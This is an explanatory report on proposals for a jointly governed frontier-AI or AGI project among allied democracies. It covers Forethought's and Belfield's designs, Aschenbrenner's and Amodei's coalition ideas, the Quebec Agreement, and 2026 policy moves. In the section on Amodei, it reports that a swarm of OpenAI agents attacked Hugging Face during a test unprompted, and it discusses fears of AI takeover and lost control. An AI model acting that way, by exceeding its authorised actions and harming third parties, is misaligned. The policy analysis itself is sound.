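# Proposals for a Joint Advanced-AI Project among Allied Democracies

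## What a joint AI project would have to settle

In a joint advanced-AI project, several democratic governments would together sponsor and oversee the building of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Private companies build these models today, and the strongest come from American firms. Proposals for allied governments to build them jointly appear mostly in papers and essays. The designs range from a US-run project that consults allies, to a treaty organisation in which states' votes are weighted by shareholding, to a consortium that excludes the United States.

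Many of the proposals look past current models to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that authors define differently. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with one of the more detailed designs, uses a demanding definition of AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people do, and more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The note counts a project as international if it is "sponsored by and meaningfully overseen by the governments of multiple countries". A state that only contributes money, or that hears of decisions afterwards, would presumably not count as meaningfully overseeing the project.

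Allied countries would pursue a joint project partly to reduce their dependence on the United States. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model at the time, and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, and later lifted both restrictions. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sam Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil see the episode as a reminder of how much the rest of the world relies on Washington's goodwill for frontier AI. They describe building a model together as one of several possible responses. A country could also build its own, look for a chokepoint in the supply chain that gives it leverage, or concentrate on adopting what others make.

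### Training, weights and compute

A model of this kind is a file containing a very long list of numbers called weights. To train it, developers feed a program huge amounts of text or other data, let it make predictions, and have it adjust the weights slightly so that its next predictions are better. The program repeats this a great many times. Running the model means using the final weights to calculate an answer to a user's request.

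Both steps need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Developers measure a training run in FLOP (arithmetic operations) and often count chips in H100 equivalents, after an Nvidia chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), a Cambridge paper by Haydn Belfield, proposes several institutions borrowed from nuclear governance. Belfield puts the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 10,000 times the figure for GPT-2. He thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030, which would take tens of millions of H100 equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and cumulative investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

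Those projected sums are the main economic reason for pooling. Belfield assumes that more compute will keep producing better models. He accepts that his scenarios would be much less compelling if that stopped, or if better algorithms or training across many sites made giant clusters unnecessary.

Training is expensive, but copying the result costs almost nothing. Anyone who gets hold of the file has the finished model, and needs far fewer chips to run a copy than the developer needed to train it. The owners cannot call the copy back or see what its new holder does with it. Nor can they rely on the safety behaviour they trained in, because whoever has the weights can train the model further and strip that behaviour out. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American research institute. By his account no company had reached the third level in September 2024, so none could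 be confident of stopping cybercrime syndicates or disloyal insiders, let alone a capable state. (That is a two-year-old assessment, and companies may have improved since.)

Owners can share a model without sharing its weights by offering structured access, in which users send queries over a network. This is safer for the owner, but it leaves users exposed to what happened to foreign customers in June 2026.

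### Four questions and two conditions

Any design for a joint project has to settle who owns the project and its models, who supplies the money and compute, who holds the weights, and who decides on training, deployment and release. Different parties can fill these roles, so the largest funder need not own most of the project, hold the weights or make the decisions. Much of the ingenuity in the proposals goes into separating the roles.

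Ownership covers the organisation, the intellectual property in its models and the claim on any profits. A treaty organisation might own everything and hire a company to do the engineering, or governments might take shares in a company that owns the models. The arrangement determines who may sell the results and who earns from them.

A state can contribute cash, or it can offer chips, electricity or staff. The location of the data centres also matters, because a host state has physical power over the machines on its territory however ownership of the project is divided. Forethought explicitly plans for the danger that the United States takes full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI.

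Custody of the weights raises a similar problem. A member that has a vote, but has no copy of the weights and cannot block others from making one, has to trust whoever holds them. Giving every member a full copy would solve this, but it would also increase the number of places from which a thief or a defecting government could take the weights.

"Control of the project" covers decisions with very different consequences. Starting a training run commits money and chips. Deployment lets people use the model, and the operator can usually switch it off later. Publishing the weights is irreversible. A government might accept being outvoted on the budget for a training run but still insist on a veto over release. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) builds on this difference. Its core idea is that other countries can get most of the benefit from real influence over a fairly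 small number of decisions, while the United States makes the day-to-day ones.

Membership affects every other question the project would have to settle. Forethought expects a small group to reach agreement faster, but a small group of rich democracies would leave out most of the world's population and could be accused of having no right to decide for everyone else. Belfield would exclude rivals. He considers a joint US–China project neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has military uses and the risk of espionage is very high.

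The other condition is exclusivity, a rule that frontier training may take place only inside the project or with its permission. Such a rule would let members vote on the pace and direction of the technology as a whole, rather than only on the conduct of one laboratory among competitors. Forethought puts at least a short-term monopoly near the top of its requirements. A developer without close rivals could slow down at dangerous moments (Forethought thinks that even pauses of a few months might be hugely valuable), hold back or ban the riskiest uses, and guard the weights more easily. The drawbacks are that member governments would have to forbid their own companies to do some of their most valuable work, and that no outside competitor could check a mistake or an abuse inside the project.

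### What a joint project competes with

A joint project could have serious faults and still be better than what would happen otherwise. Forethought compares it with private companies under regulation, a US-only government project and a global project led by the United Nations. Belfield compares it with private and national projects, but not with a UN-led one.

Private development has the major advantage that it already exists. Belfield objects that companies would be making decisions that affect all of humanity, with little guarantee that the benefits would be widely shared. Competition, shareholders and limited funds also push companies to deploy quickly, and they would not bear all the harm if something went wrong. He also thinks they are less secure than states. Forethought agrees that more government involvement could improve security, but its main argument for a joint project is that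 it is more likely to achieve a monopoly, which could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment (AI pursuing aims that its makers did not intend). It lists concentration and abuse of power, and less innovation, as drawbacks. The monopoly is therefore both the main attraction and the main danger of a joint project, and a reader who trusts regulators to restrain competing companies has much less reason to want it.

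The main argument for a joint project over a US-only one is that it would restrain the leading country. Forethought thinks partner governments would limit what any one country could do, which would lower the risk that somebody uses AI to establish a dictatorship. It also thinks a joint project would have more legitimacy and be more likely to share benefits by formal agreement. Pooled resources might also give the project a longer lead over competitors, which could allow it to pause during an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI speeds up AI research) and reduce the pressure to build dangerous military applications.

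But joint decisions may be slow or bad. Forethought worries that bureaucracy could let competitors catch up, or cause incompetence that ends in AI systems taking over. It also worries that more participants would make secrets harder to keep. It isn't clear which effect on the lead would be larger, and neither author has evidence to settle this.

A UN-led project has the strongest claim to represent everyone. Forethought grants that a coalition of democracies would be less legitimate and less likely to include China, and that China's exclusion could lead to racing or conflict. It still prefers the coalition because it considers it more feasible, less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council and under less pressure to make concessions to authoritarian states.

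Belfield turns his own comparison into ranks on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

| Property | What Belfield means by it | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits broadly | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Physical, staff and cyber protection strong enough to prevent theft of the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
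| Safe | No deployment until rigorous tests show the system to be safe and aligned | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No harmful race that leads developers to take shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Low risk of instability or war, for example with a state that feels threatened | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Low risk that the deployer uses the AI to manipulate people or erode democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
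| Feasible | A sufficient chance of actually happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are Belfield's judgement, not measurements. He says that the field has no consensus and that he wants to contribute to the debate rather than resolve it. The allied project's five first places are also less decisive than they look. "Non-adversarial" and "peaceful" both depend heavily on how rival states would react, so someone who expects Beijing to fear an American-led bloc more than America alone would dispute both rankings. The project ranks first for safety partly because Belfield assumes it would be exclusive, with frontier training consolidated at one cluster. Much of that advantage would disappear if companies kept training their own frontier models outside it. Feasibility also matters more than the other six criteria, because the project can't meet any of them unless it starts.

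Forethought's author also tentatively considers an international AGI project the most desirable feasible option. He hesitates mainly because the arrangement would be so unusual, might make bad decisions, and could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. Forethought labels the series work in progress and has no current plan to continue it. The argument for working out the details anyway is that some event could suddenly shift political opinion, and leaders in a hurry would then adopt whatever plan was available.

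### What governments had agreed to by December 2026

As far as the public record to early December 2026 shows, no group of governments has committed to building AGI together, and the United States and its allies have announced no joint frontier laboratory. The closest project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched it on 2 December. According to the French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), its first phase will have more than €1 billion, including an initial €800 million over five years from private partners such as the chipmaker AMD. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years.

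Whether EFAI counts as a joint frontier laboratory depends on how strictly one defines "frontier". Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, a trade report, describes it as a lab for frontier models that should start work in the second quarter of 2027. The founders talk of going beyond large language models, and their themes include models of the physical world, new learning methods and simulation. The scale is modest in any case, since a hundred million chip-hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, while Belfield's projection for 2030 is tens of millions of chips.

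EFAI's founders have answered some of the four questions and left others open. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that a consortium of states, still in preparation, is to hold shares in the laboratory, while the laboratory chooses projects and divides computing time among them. The private contribution combines money, computing time and engineering help, but the founders have not said how much of it is cash or set the licences for models and weights. They do not claim exclusivity, since they want Europe to keep supporting its existing AI companies alongside the new lab.

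Other agreements from the same autumn concern testing, supply chains or shared infrastructure. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to share information about risks, coordinate evaluations and work on technical standards (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). In November, six governments, including Canada and France, and ten companies promised a common framework for evaluation and risk management (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and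 security*).

The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a supply-chain agreement, in mid-November. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) mentions working groups on innovation policy, adoption and security but no shared model. The signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies.

Canada has moved closer to Europe on compute by joining the EU's supercomputing network, which will let Canadian researchers and firms apply for time on JUPITER, a machine in Germany, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. For the models themselves, though, Ottawa will invest up to $1.6 billion in a company, Canada's Cohere, which is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*.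 Germany's Schwarz Group is also investing in Cohere, and Schwarz's computing arm is a founding partner of EFAI.

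## A US-led coalition to build superintelligence first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, on 4 June 2024. He expected AGI around 2027 and superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of intellectual work) by 2030. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) summarizes his definition of AGI as AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above human level. This definition is less demanding than Forethought's because it leaves out physical work and has no cost requirement.

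In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that democracies must reach superintelligence first, and with time to spare. In another chapter, *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will take charge of developing it and bring allies in. He says his main claim there is descriptive, not normative, but he also recommends a government project, calling it the only sane option.

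### Why Washington would take over

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from military power. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, compressing a century of weapons development into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had equipment some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its missiles and submarines. The rest of his argument depends on this claim, which he supports with analogy and speculation. He does not model how quickly an army could build and field what the AI invents.

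If the claim is right, private development looks reckless. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government. Chinese spies could steal the weights, and Aschenbrenner doubts that any company could stop them without help from US intelligence, extreme vetting of staff and state protection for the data centres. Whoever ran the project would also have to make very hard decisions quickly. He imagines ambiguous safety measurements making a three-month delay to the next training run seem wise, just as intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he thinks a startup would handle it worse.

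He expects officials to do little until a frightening demonstration or the discovery of a theft changes their minds, much as Washington went from complacency to trillions in spending within weeks in early 2020. The project would then be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028. He suggests a joint venture between the AI companies, the cloud providers and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, so the project need not involve nationalisation. The companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Companies could sell civilian applications once the most dangerous period had passed.

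Some of this has become easier to imagine since 2024. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, as *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a possible legal route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government took most of the available compute this way, frontier training elsewhere would stop without an explicit ban. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over who sets the terms for military use of Claude, and Anthropic refused to give way.

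Threatening to commandeer a finished model falls far short of a government programme to build one. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet the US government mostly buys them, because nationalisation is costly and the government can keep its secrets and technological edge without it. Aschenbrenner could answer that his project would also consist mostly of contracts, but that makes his forecast easy to satisfy and not very informative for allies. Allies could conceivably join a merged national laboratory as partners, but they would have nothing to join if the Pentagon simply bought services from Anthropic or OpenAI.

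### The inner circle and the wider offer

*The Project* discusses allies in one short passage. Aschenbrenner would include Britain because Google DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and NATO and other core democratic allies for their industry. The coalition would have more talent and resources than the United States alone, and would control the whole supply chain. He also expects the allies to provide "helpful checks and balances" on how the coalition uses superintelligence.

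A much broader group, including non-democracies, would get a different offer, which he models on Atoms for Peace and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against these countries. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept limits on uses with military potential. China would get its own version of the deal once it was clear that the United States would win. It would accept non-proliferation and safety rules in exchange for a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the benefits.

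Aschenbrenner doesn't say how the inner allies would vote, what they would own or whether any of them would hold the weights, but he does say that the giant data centres should be in the United States and that American intelligence should help secure them. America would presumably be the host state and have sole custody of the weights, since giving allies copies would be hard to reconcile with his fear of theft. It is therefore unclear what the allied "checks" would consist of. The only concrete right he mentions comes from his suggestion that the inner alliance might look like the Quebec Agreement.

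### The Quebec Agreement and its collapse

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. British scientists had concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, and their findings helped persuade the United States to commit to a full effort. By early 1943 the American programme was far larger than the British one, and the Americans had started withholding information. Britain couldn't afford to build its own bomb during the war, so Churchill wanted it to regain access to the American programme.

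The two leaders promised never to use the weapon against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without each other's consent. They also set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, to agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes. Scientists working on the same part of the problem could exchange results freely, but sharing information about the design and operation of the big production plants needed special arrangements that the committee had to approve.

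In return, Churchill gave up any claim to post-war industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair, because the United States was paying most of the cost of production. This left Britain with an equal say over using the bomb, a minority of seats on the committee, and no guaranteed share of the profits.

The consent rule operated once, on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test, when the British representatives on the committee agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Britain had no wish to refuse, so nobody knows how the United States would have responded to a veto.

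In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed, at Hyde Park, that full collaboration would continue after the war until both sides agreed to end it. Congress ended it without Britain's agreement through the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946 and which prohibited sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country. Most of the legislators who wrote the act didn't know about the Quebec Agreement, since Roosevelt had never submitted it to the Senate. When leading senators learned in 1947 that Britain had a veto over American weapons, they were furious, and in January 1948 Britain gave up the veto in return for relief from the commercial clause and a narrow exchange of technical information. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, but the two countries resumed extensive nuclear sharing only in 1958, after Britain had also developed a hydrogen bomb.

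On this record, an ally that doesn't possess the product seems to have rights only as long as the possessor wants to honour them. Britain had a signed promise from the president, a seat on the committee and scientists inside the project, but none of these let it object effectively when the law changed. Britain did benefit from having resources of its own. Its influence over uranium supplies gave it some bargaining power in 1948, and the scientists who came home brought knowledge that helped build the British bomb.

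A modern project could avoid some of these mistakes. A public treaty with Senate approval would be harder to forget than a secret executive agreement, although under American law Congress can still override a treaty with a later statute. But an ally's right to consent would be harder to enforce for AI than for the bomb. Dropping a bomb is a single event that everyone can see, so an ally knows whether its consent was sought. An operator can run a model millions of times a day inside its own data centres, so a right to approve each use would mean little unless the ally could also inspect the machines.

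### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a looser arrangement in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually even the adversaries would be better off taking the deal than competing. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes the passages on military superiority and the offer to other countries.

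This closely resembles Aschenbrenner's wider offer, and Amodei also compares it to Atoms for Peace. But his entente is a strategy for a group of states, with no joint laboratory. Companies would still build and own the models, presumably in competition with each other. An ally would contribute by guarding its part of the chip supply chain and backing the coalition abroad, but would have no claim to any model's weights. The entente would therefore be easier to start than a merged project but would give allies less.

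Amodei has since changed his view on speed. In January 2026 he told an audience in Davos that developers couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). By September he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down, because AI had started to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

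Amodei's plan has three steps, though he doesn't insist on the order. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so they can check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, presumably because of competition law, and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes a range of possible agreements between them, from banning certain dangerous uses to limiting how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei thinks a broad limit on the overall pace would be much harder, because the reward for cheating could be enormous.

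The entente remains in this plan as a limit on the slowdown, because democracies can slow only by as much as they lead China. Amodei therefore wants tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centres, along with better protection against theft. He believes these measures would widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. The timing may not work. He hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research, but Kumari cites reporting that American companies are only months ahead, and the swarm Amodei fears could arrive well before the controls take full effect. By his own logic, the first slowdown would have to be short unless China agreed to join it.

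### Would a race for the lead make things worse?

Both men want the coalition to have a lead partly so that it has time for safety. Aschenbrenner argues that a two-month lead leaves no room for caution, while a two-year lead would let the coalition stop for six months at a critical point. But a rival can see the lead growing and may act before finding out how the coalition will use it.

Bauschard (2026) argues against Amodei in *The Race to What?* that if Beijing believes American companies are close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage becomes permanent. Chinese commentators have read Amodei's essay as hostile. *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik based on a Chinese state newspaper's article, quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who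 finds it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. The article shows how Chinese state media want to present the proposal, which is some evidence of Beijing's attitude but very little evidence of what Beijing would do.

Other critics think the strategy would defeat itself even without a Chinese attack. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that it runs against America's security interests because nobody knows how to control AGI, and the winner of the race could lose control of what it had built. *Against Aschenbrenner* disputes Aschenbrenner's claim to be merely describing the future, arguing that telling officials AI is a contest for national survival makes them more likely to treat it as one.

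Aschenbrenner accepts much of the danger, writing that the incentives for a first strike will be tremendous and that states will want to disable their enemies' data centres before someone pulls irreversibly ahead. But he argues that a treaty would be even less stable. Cold War arms control worked because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so a cheater who built more still couldn't win. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a cheater could win outright, and each side would expect the other to try. He therefore wants the coalition to get ahead first and then offer China a deal generous enough to discourage a last-ditch attack.

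This reply depends heavily on the claim that a few months would be decisive. If turning a better model into a better army takes many years of manufacturing and training, as Bauschard's emphasis on industry and logistics suggests, a cheater gains less, so a treaty becomes more plausible and racing less necessary. And if Aschenbrenner is right about the stakes, his own deal would require China to accept a promise of non-interference from a country that could break it at will, which is a worse version of Britain's position in 1946. Beijing would have good reason to act before it reached that point.

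Another concern is what the winning government might do at home. A writer in Current Affairs accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm a US administration that the writer considers dangerous. Aschenbrenner argues that the American military could already seize power, but that courts, laws and officers who would refuse illegal orders have prevented this for centuries. He trusts those institutions far more than a company board, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. But he also warns that a dictator with superintelligence could have perfectly obedient robotic soldiers and police, and so face no risk of a coup. The same machines would let an American president do without the officers Aschenbrenner relies on to refuse illegal orders. He doesn't resolve this problem, which makes the lack of detail about allies'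 rights more serious.

Amodei's answer is that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, as The Decoder reports in *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 shows that a private company can sometimes insist on limits, but also how much pressure a government can apply. Aschenbrenner's merged project might leave no independent company to refuse.

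### What Washington has done with its allies

American policy in 2025 and 2026 has mostly treated allies as customers and suppliers. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have given 18 close allies and partners nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries, including some NATO members such as Poland. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. In July, Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Buyers of these packages have no say in how the next model is trained.

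The United States signed bilateral "technology prosperity" agreements with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea in October. These are non-binding memoranda that cover research cooperation, standards and investment in AI and other technologies such as quantum computing. Aschenbrenner's proposed inner circle included all three countries, but none of the agreements provides for a joint frontier model or gives the partner a vote over an American model.

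Washington has gone further towards a bloc on supply chains. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported in June that the State Department was expanding Pax Silica, an initiative to bring partners into a US-led AI and chip network and reduce reliance on Chinese technology. Pax Silica is the part of American policy closest to the entente. The administration has been less consistent about keeping chips from China, and by January 2026 it had eased the export restrictions that Amodei considers essential. It also rejects his proposed slowdown, and Kumari notes that Trump has opposed calls for one on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

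Experts cited by Axios think that improvised decisions about who may use advanced models have hurt Washington's own effort to sell American AI abroad. The clearest case was the suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that at the start of July the European Commission was negotiating directly with Anthropic for access to Mythos and using an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime. An EU delegation was also in the United States to prepare a dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. The two sides still had to settle what the dialogue would cover, how often they would meet and how senior the officials would be.

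## A public-private partnership between the United States and its allies

Belfield says more than Aschenbrenner or Amodei about what allies would do in an American-led project. In the last part of his Cambridge paper, written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, he proposes a partnership of the US government, allied governments and Western AI companies. Together they would build giant clusters of chips and train frontier models on them, eventually up to AGI. Allies would share the costs, supply resources that the United States lacks and have access to the finished models, but they probably wouldn't have a vote.

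The likely members are Britain, some EU countries such as the Netherlands or France, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The companies could include Nvidia, TSMC and ASML from the chip industry; the data-centre owners Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta; and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Taiwan would be an awkward member because the United States has no formal diplomatic relations with it, but the project would be very hard to run without TSMC, which makes its most advanced chips there.

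People often call this kind of project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield thinks a better model for frontier AI is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which the United States and its allies developed the F-35 fighter jet. CERN's research has little military use, so even rival states can take part. Belfield still accepts part of the CERN comparison. European governments pooled their money for CERN because particle accelerators had outgrown the budgets of universities and then of small countries, and AI clusters are becoming more expensive in much the same way.

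### From a pilot project to control of the chips

Belfield divides the project into five phases. In the first, governments would agree on a pilot, including its funding, private partners and site. Other customers would have ordered the best chips on the market by the time this planning was finished, so the partnership would promise to buy the next generation of chips before they existed.

Economists call this an advance market commitment. Donors have used such commitments for vaccines, promising to buy them before development is finished so that companies have a reason to invest. Nvidia already has strong reasons to design better AI chips, so for this project the commitment would mostly secure priority access to them. The long wait for delivery would suit governments, which tend to buy slowly.

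In the second phase, the partnership would use these chips to train one frontier model, mainly to show that the arrangement worked. Belfield also wants the pilot to set an example by assessing risks before training, testing the model during and after it, and keeping security strong enough to withstand spying by states.

If the pilot succeeded, members would buy another generation of chips, build a bigger cluster and train again. On the trends Belfield uses, they would face this decision every one to two years. CERN grew similarly, funding one accelerator at a time. No government would have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at the start, and each could see how its partners behaved before paying more. Dissatisfied allies would also have regular opportunities to withhold money, which may be their most practical influence in this design.

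The fourth phase would bring most or all frontier training into the partnership. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership, for a fixed period. Belfield says he wouldn't ban companies from training their own frontier models, but a company outside the partnership couldn't get enough of the newest chips to compete. It could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. When the partnership moved to the next generation of chips, it could pass its old ones to licensed organisations in member countries.

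This rule is gentler than a ban only if the chipmakers agree to it. They would have to turn away their largest customers, so governments would need either to outbid those customers or to force the chipmakers to refuse them. Forcing them would have nearly the same effect as a ban on frontier training, with the chipmakers enforcing it. The rule would also have to cover chip factories as well as Nvidia, because Google and others design their own chips.

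Belfield acknowledges that this phase might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. He expects some loss of innovation and variety, more bureaucracy, and a need for strong oversight by Congress and the courts to prevent misuse. He argues that rising costs are already concentrating frontier AI in a few companies, so a wide-open market is not a realistic alternative. This is a reasonable point, but going from four projects to one would still be a large change.

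The fifth phase consists of agreements with adversaries, above all China. These adversaries would stay outside the partnership, but it could let them verify some of its work. It might share edited versions of its risk assessments and test results, allow remote monitoring that doesn't reveal the model, and perhaps accept inspections. Belfield compares this to the US-Russian START treaties on nuclear weapons, under which two hostile states checked each other's arsenals. He also thinks gradual, very large investments would make it difficult for any member to hide a second project of similar size.

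Monitoring might convince Beijing that there was no secret training run, but it would do less to ease fears about the public one. The partnership would continue to deny China advanced chips while openly building a technology that China might regard as a threat to its government. Belfield acknowledges that adversaries would object, but he doesn't explain what they would get in return for accepting this, apart from reassurance.

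### Who pays, who hosts and who decides

Governments, companies and large investors would all fund the partnership. Belfield expects governments to borrow most of their share, which would spread the debt across several countries. He rejects full nationalisation because buying the leading companies would cost trillions of dollars, while seizing them would provoke lawsuits and political resistance. The companies would be more likely to cooperate willingly with a partnership that let them profit.

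His cost estimates date from 2024. He put the cost of a frontier training run at $10–100 million, counting only the share of the hardware's cost that the run uses up, and thought this could reach $10–100 billion within a decade. Building the cluster typically costs about ten times as much as one run. For a model that developers might train around 2028, he projected a cluster of a million H100 equivalents, drawing 1 gigawatt and costing $10–100 billion.

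Private companies have nearly reached that scale already. The largest operational AI data centre is Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* by the research institute Epoch AI. Belfield thought that spending hundreds of billions on a single cluster would mean "betting the company". Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have since planned about $725 billion of capital spending together for 2026 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That total covers many sites and some spending unrelated to AI, but it weakens the case that the frontier will soon be too expensive for companies. The case would be stronger for the trillion-dollar clusters at the top of Belfield's projections.

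The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect the buildings, networks and staff. Belfield considers spreading the work across several countries, perhaps on existing public supercomputers, but thinks this would be slower, more expensive and harder to guard. In one experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when researchers distributed the work. He suggests that a site near an international city might make collaboration easier, as Geneva does for CERN.

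Belfield considers three existing systems for making decisions: consensus, majority vote with one vote per country, and votes weighted by contribution, as in the International Monetary Fund. He worries that any of these could cause deadlock or let other members outvote the United States. He therefore thinks the United States would most likely make the final decisions and only notify or consult allies and companies. These partners could negotiate terms before joining, object to later decisions, and leave if they were unhappy enough.

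This is mainly a prediction about what Washington would accept. Elsewhere in the paper, Belfield describes chips that would begin a training run only after several parties had each approved it with a cryptographic key, which he compares to distributing a veto. He doesn't make such keys part of the partnership, although they would give allies more power than consultation would. Companies would profit from the work, but he doesn't say how they and the governments would divide the intellectual property in the models.

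### Remote access or a national copy

Belfield considers two ways for members to use a finished model. They could have structured access through the partnership's central system, or the partnership could transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country. These organisations would run the model locally, adapt it for particular purposes and provide access to other users. Local copies could respond faster. They would also give a member some protection against a sudden decision in Washington, although Belfield emphasises the practical benefits.

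Belfield compares the licensed organisations to nuclear power stations. A central plant enriches uranium to the low level that reactors need, then ships it to power stations, and inspectors check that nobody diverts it. Similarly, the partnership would train the model and send the weights to licensees, and inspectors would check that licensees don't copy the weights or fine-tune the model in ways that give it dangerous abilities. Belfield suggests that an International AI Agency, which he also proposes in the paper, could oversee the partnership, the transfers and the licensees.

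The analogy fits production fairly well, because enriching uranium and training a frontier model both require scarce equipment that is hard to hide, but it fits inspection badly. Inspectors can detect stolen uranium by comparing the records with what is in storage, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. Stolen weights are also already a working model, whereas a thief would have to enrich reactor fuel much further before using it in a bomb. Inspectors of AI licensees would have to watch the computers and networks continuously, which is more intrusive than checking an inventory.

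### Why Washington might want allies

Belfield has to persuade the US government that including allies is worth the trouble. His first argument is that allies would share the cost. Allied governments could still contribute tens of billions, but this argument is weaker now that American companies are investing on a scale few of those governments could match. Allies' non-financial contributions are a better reason to include them.

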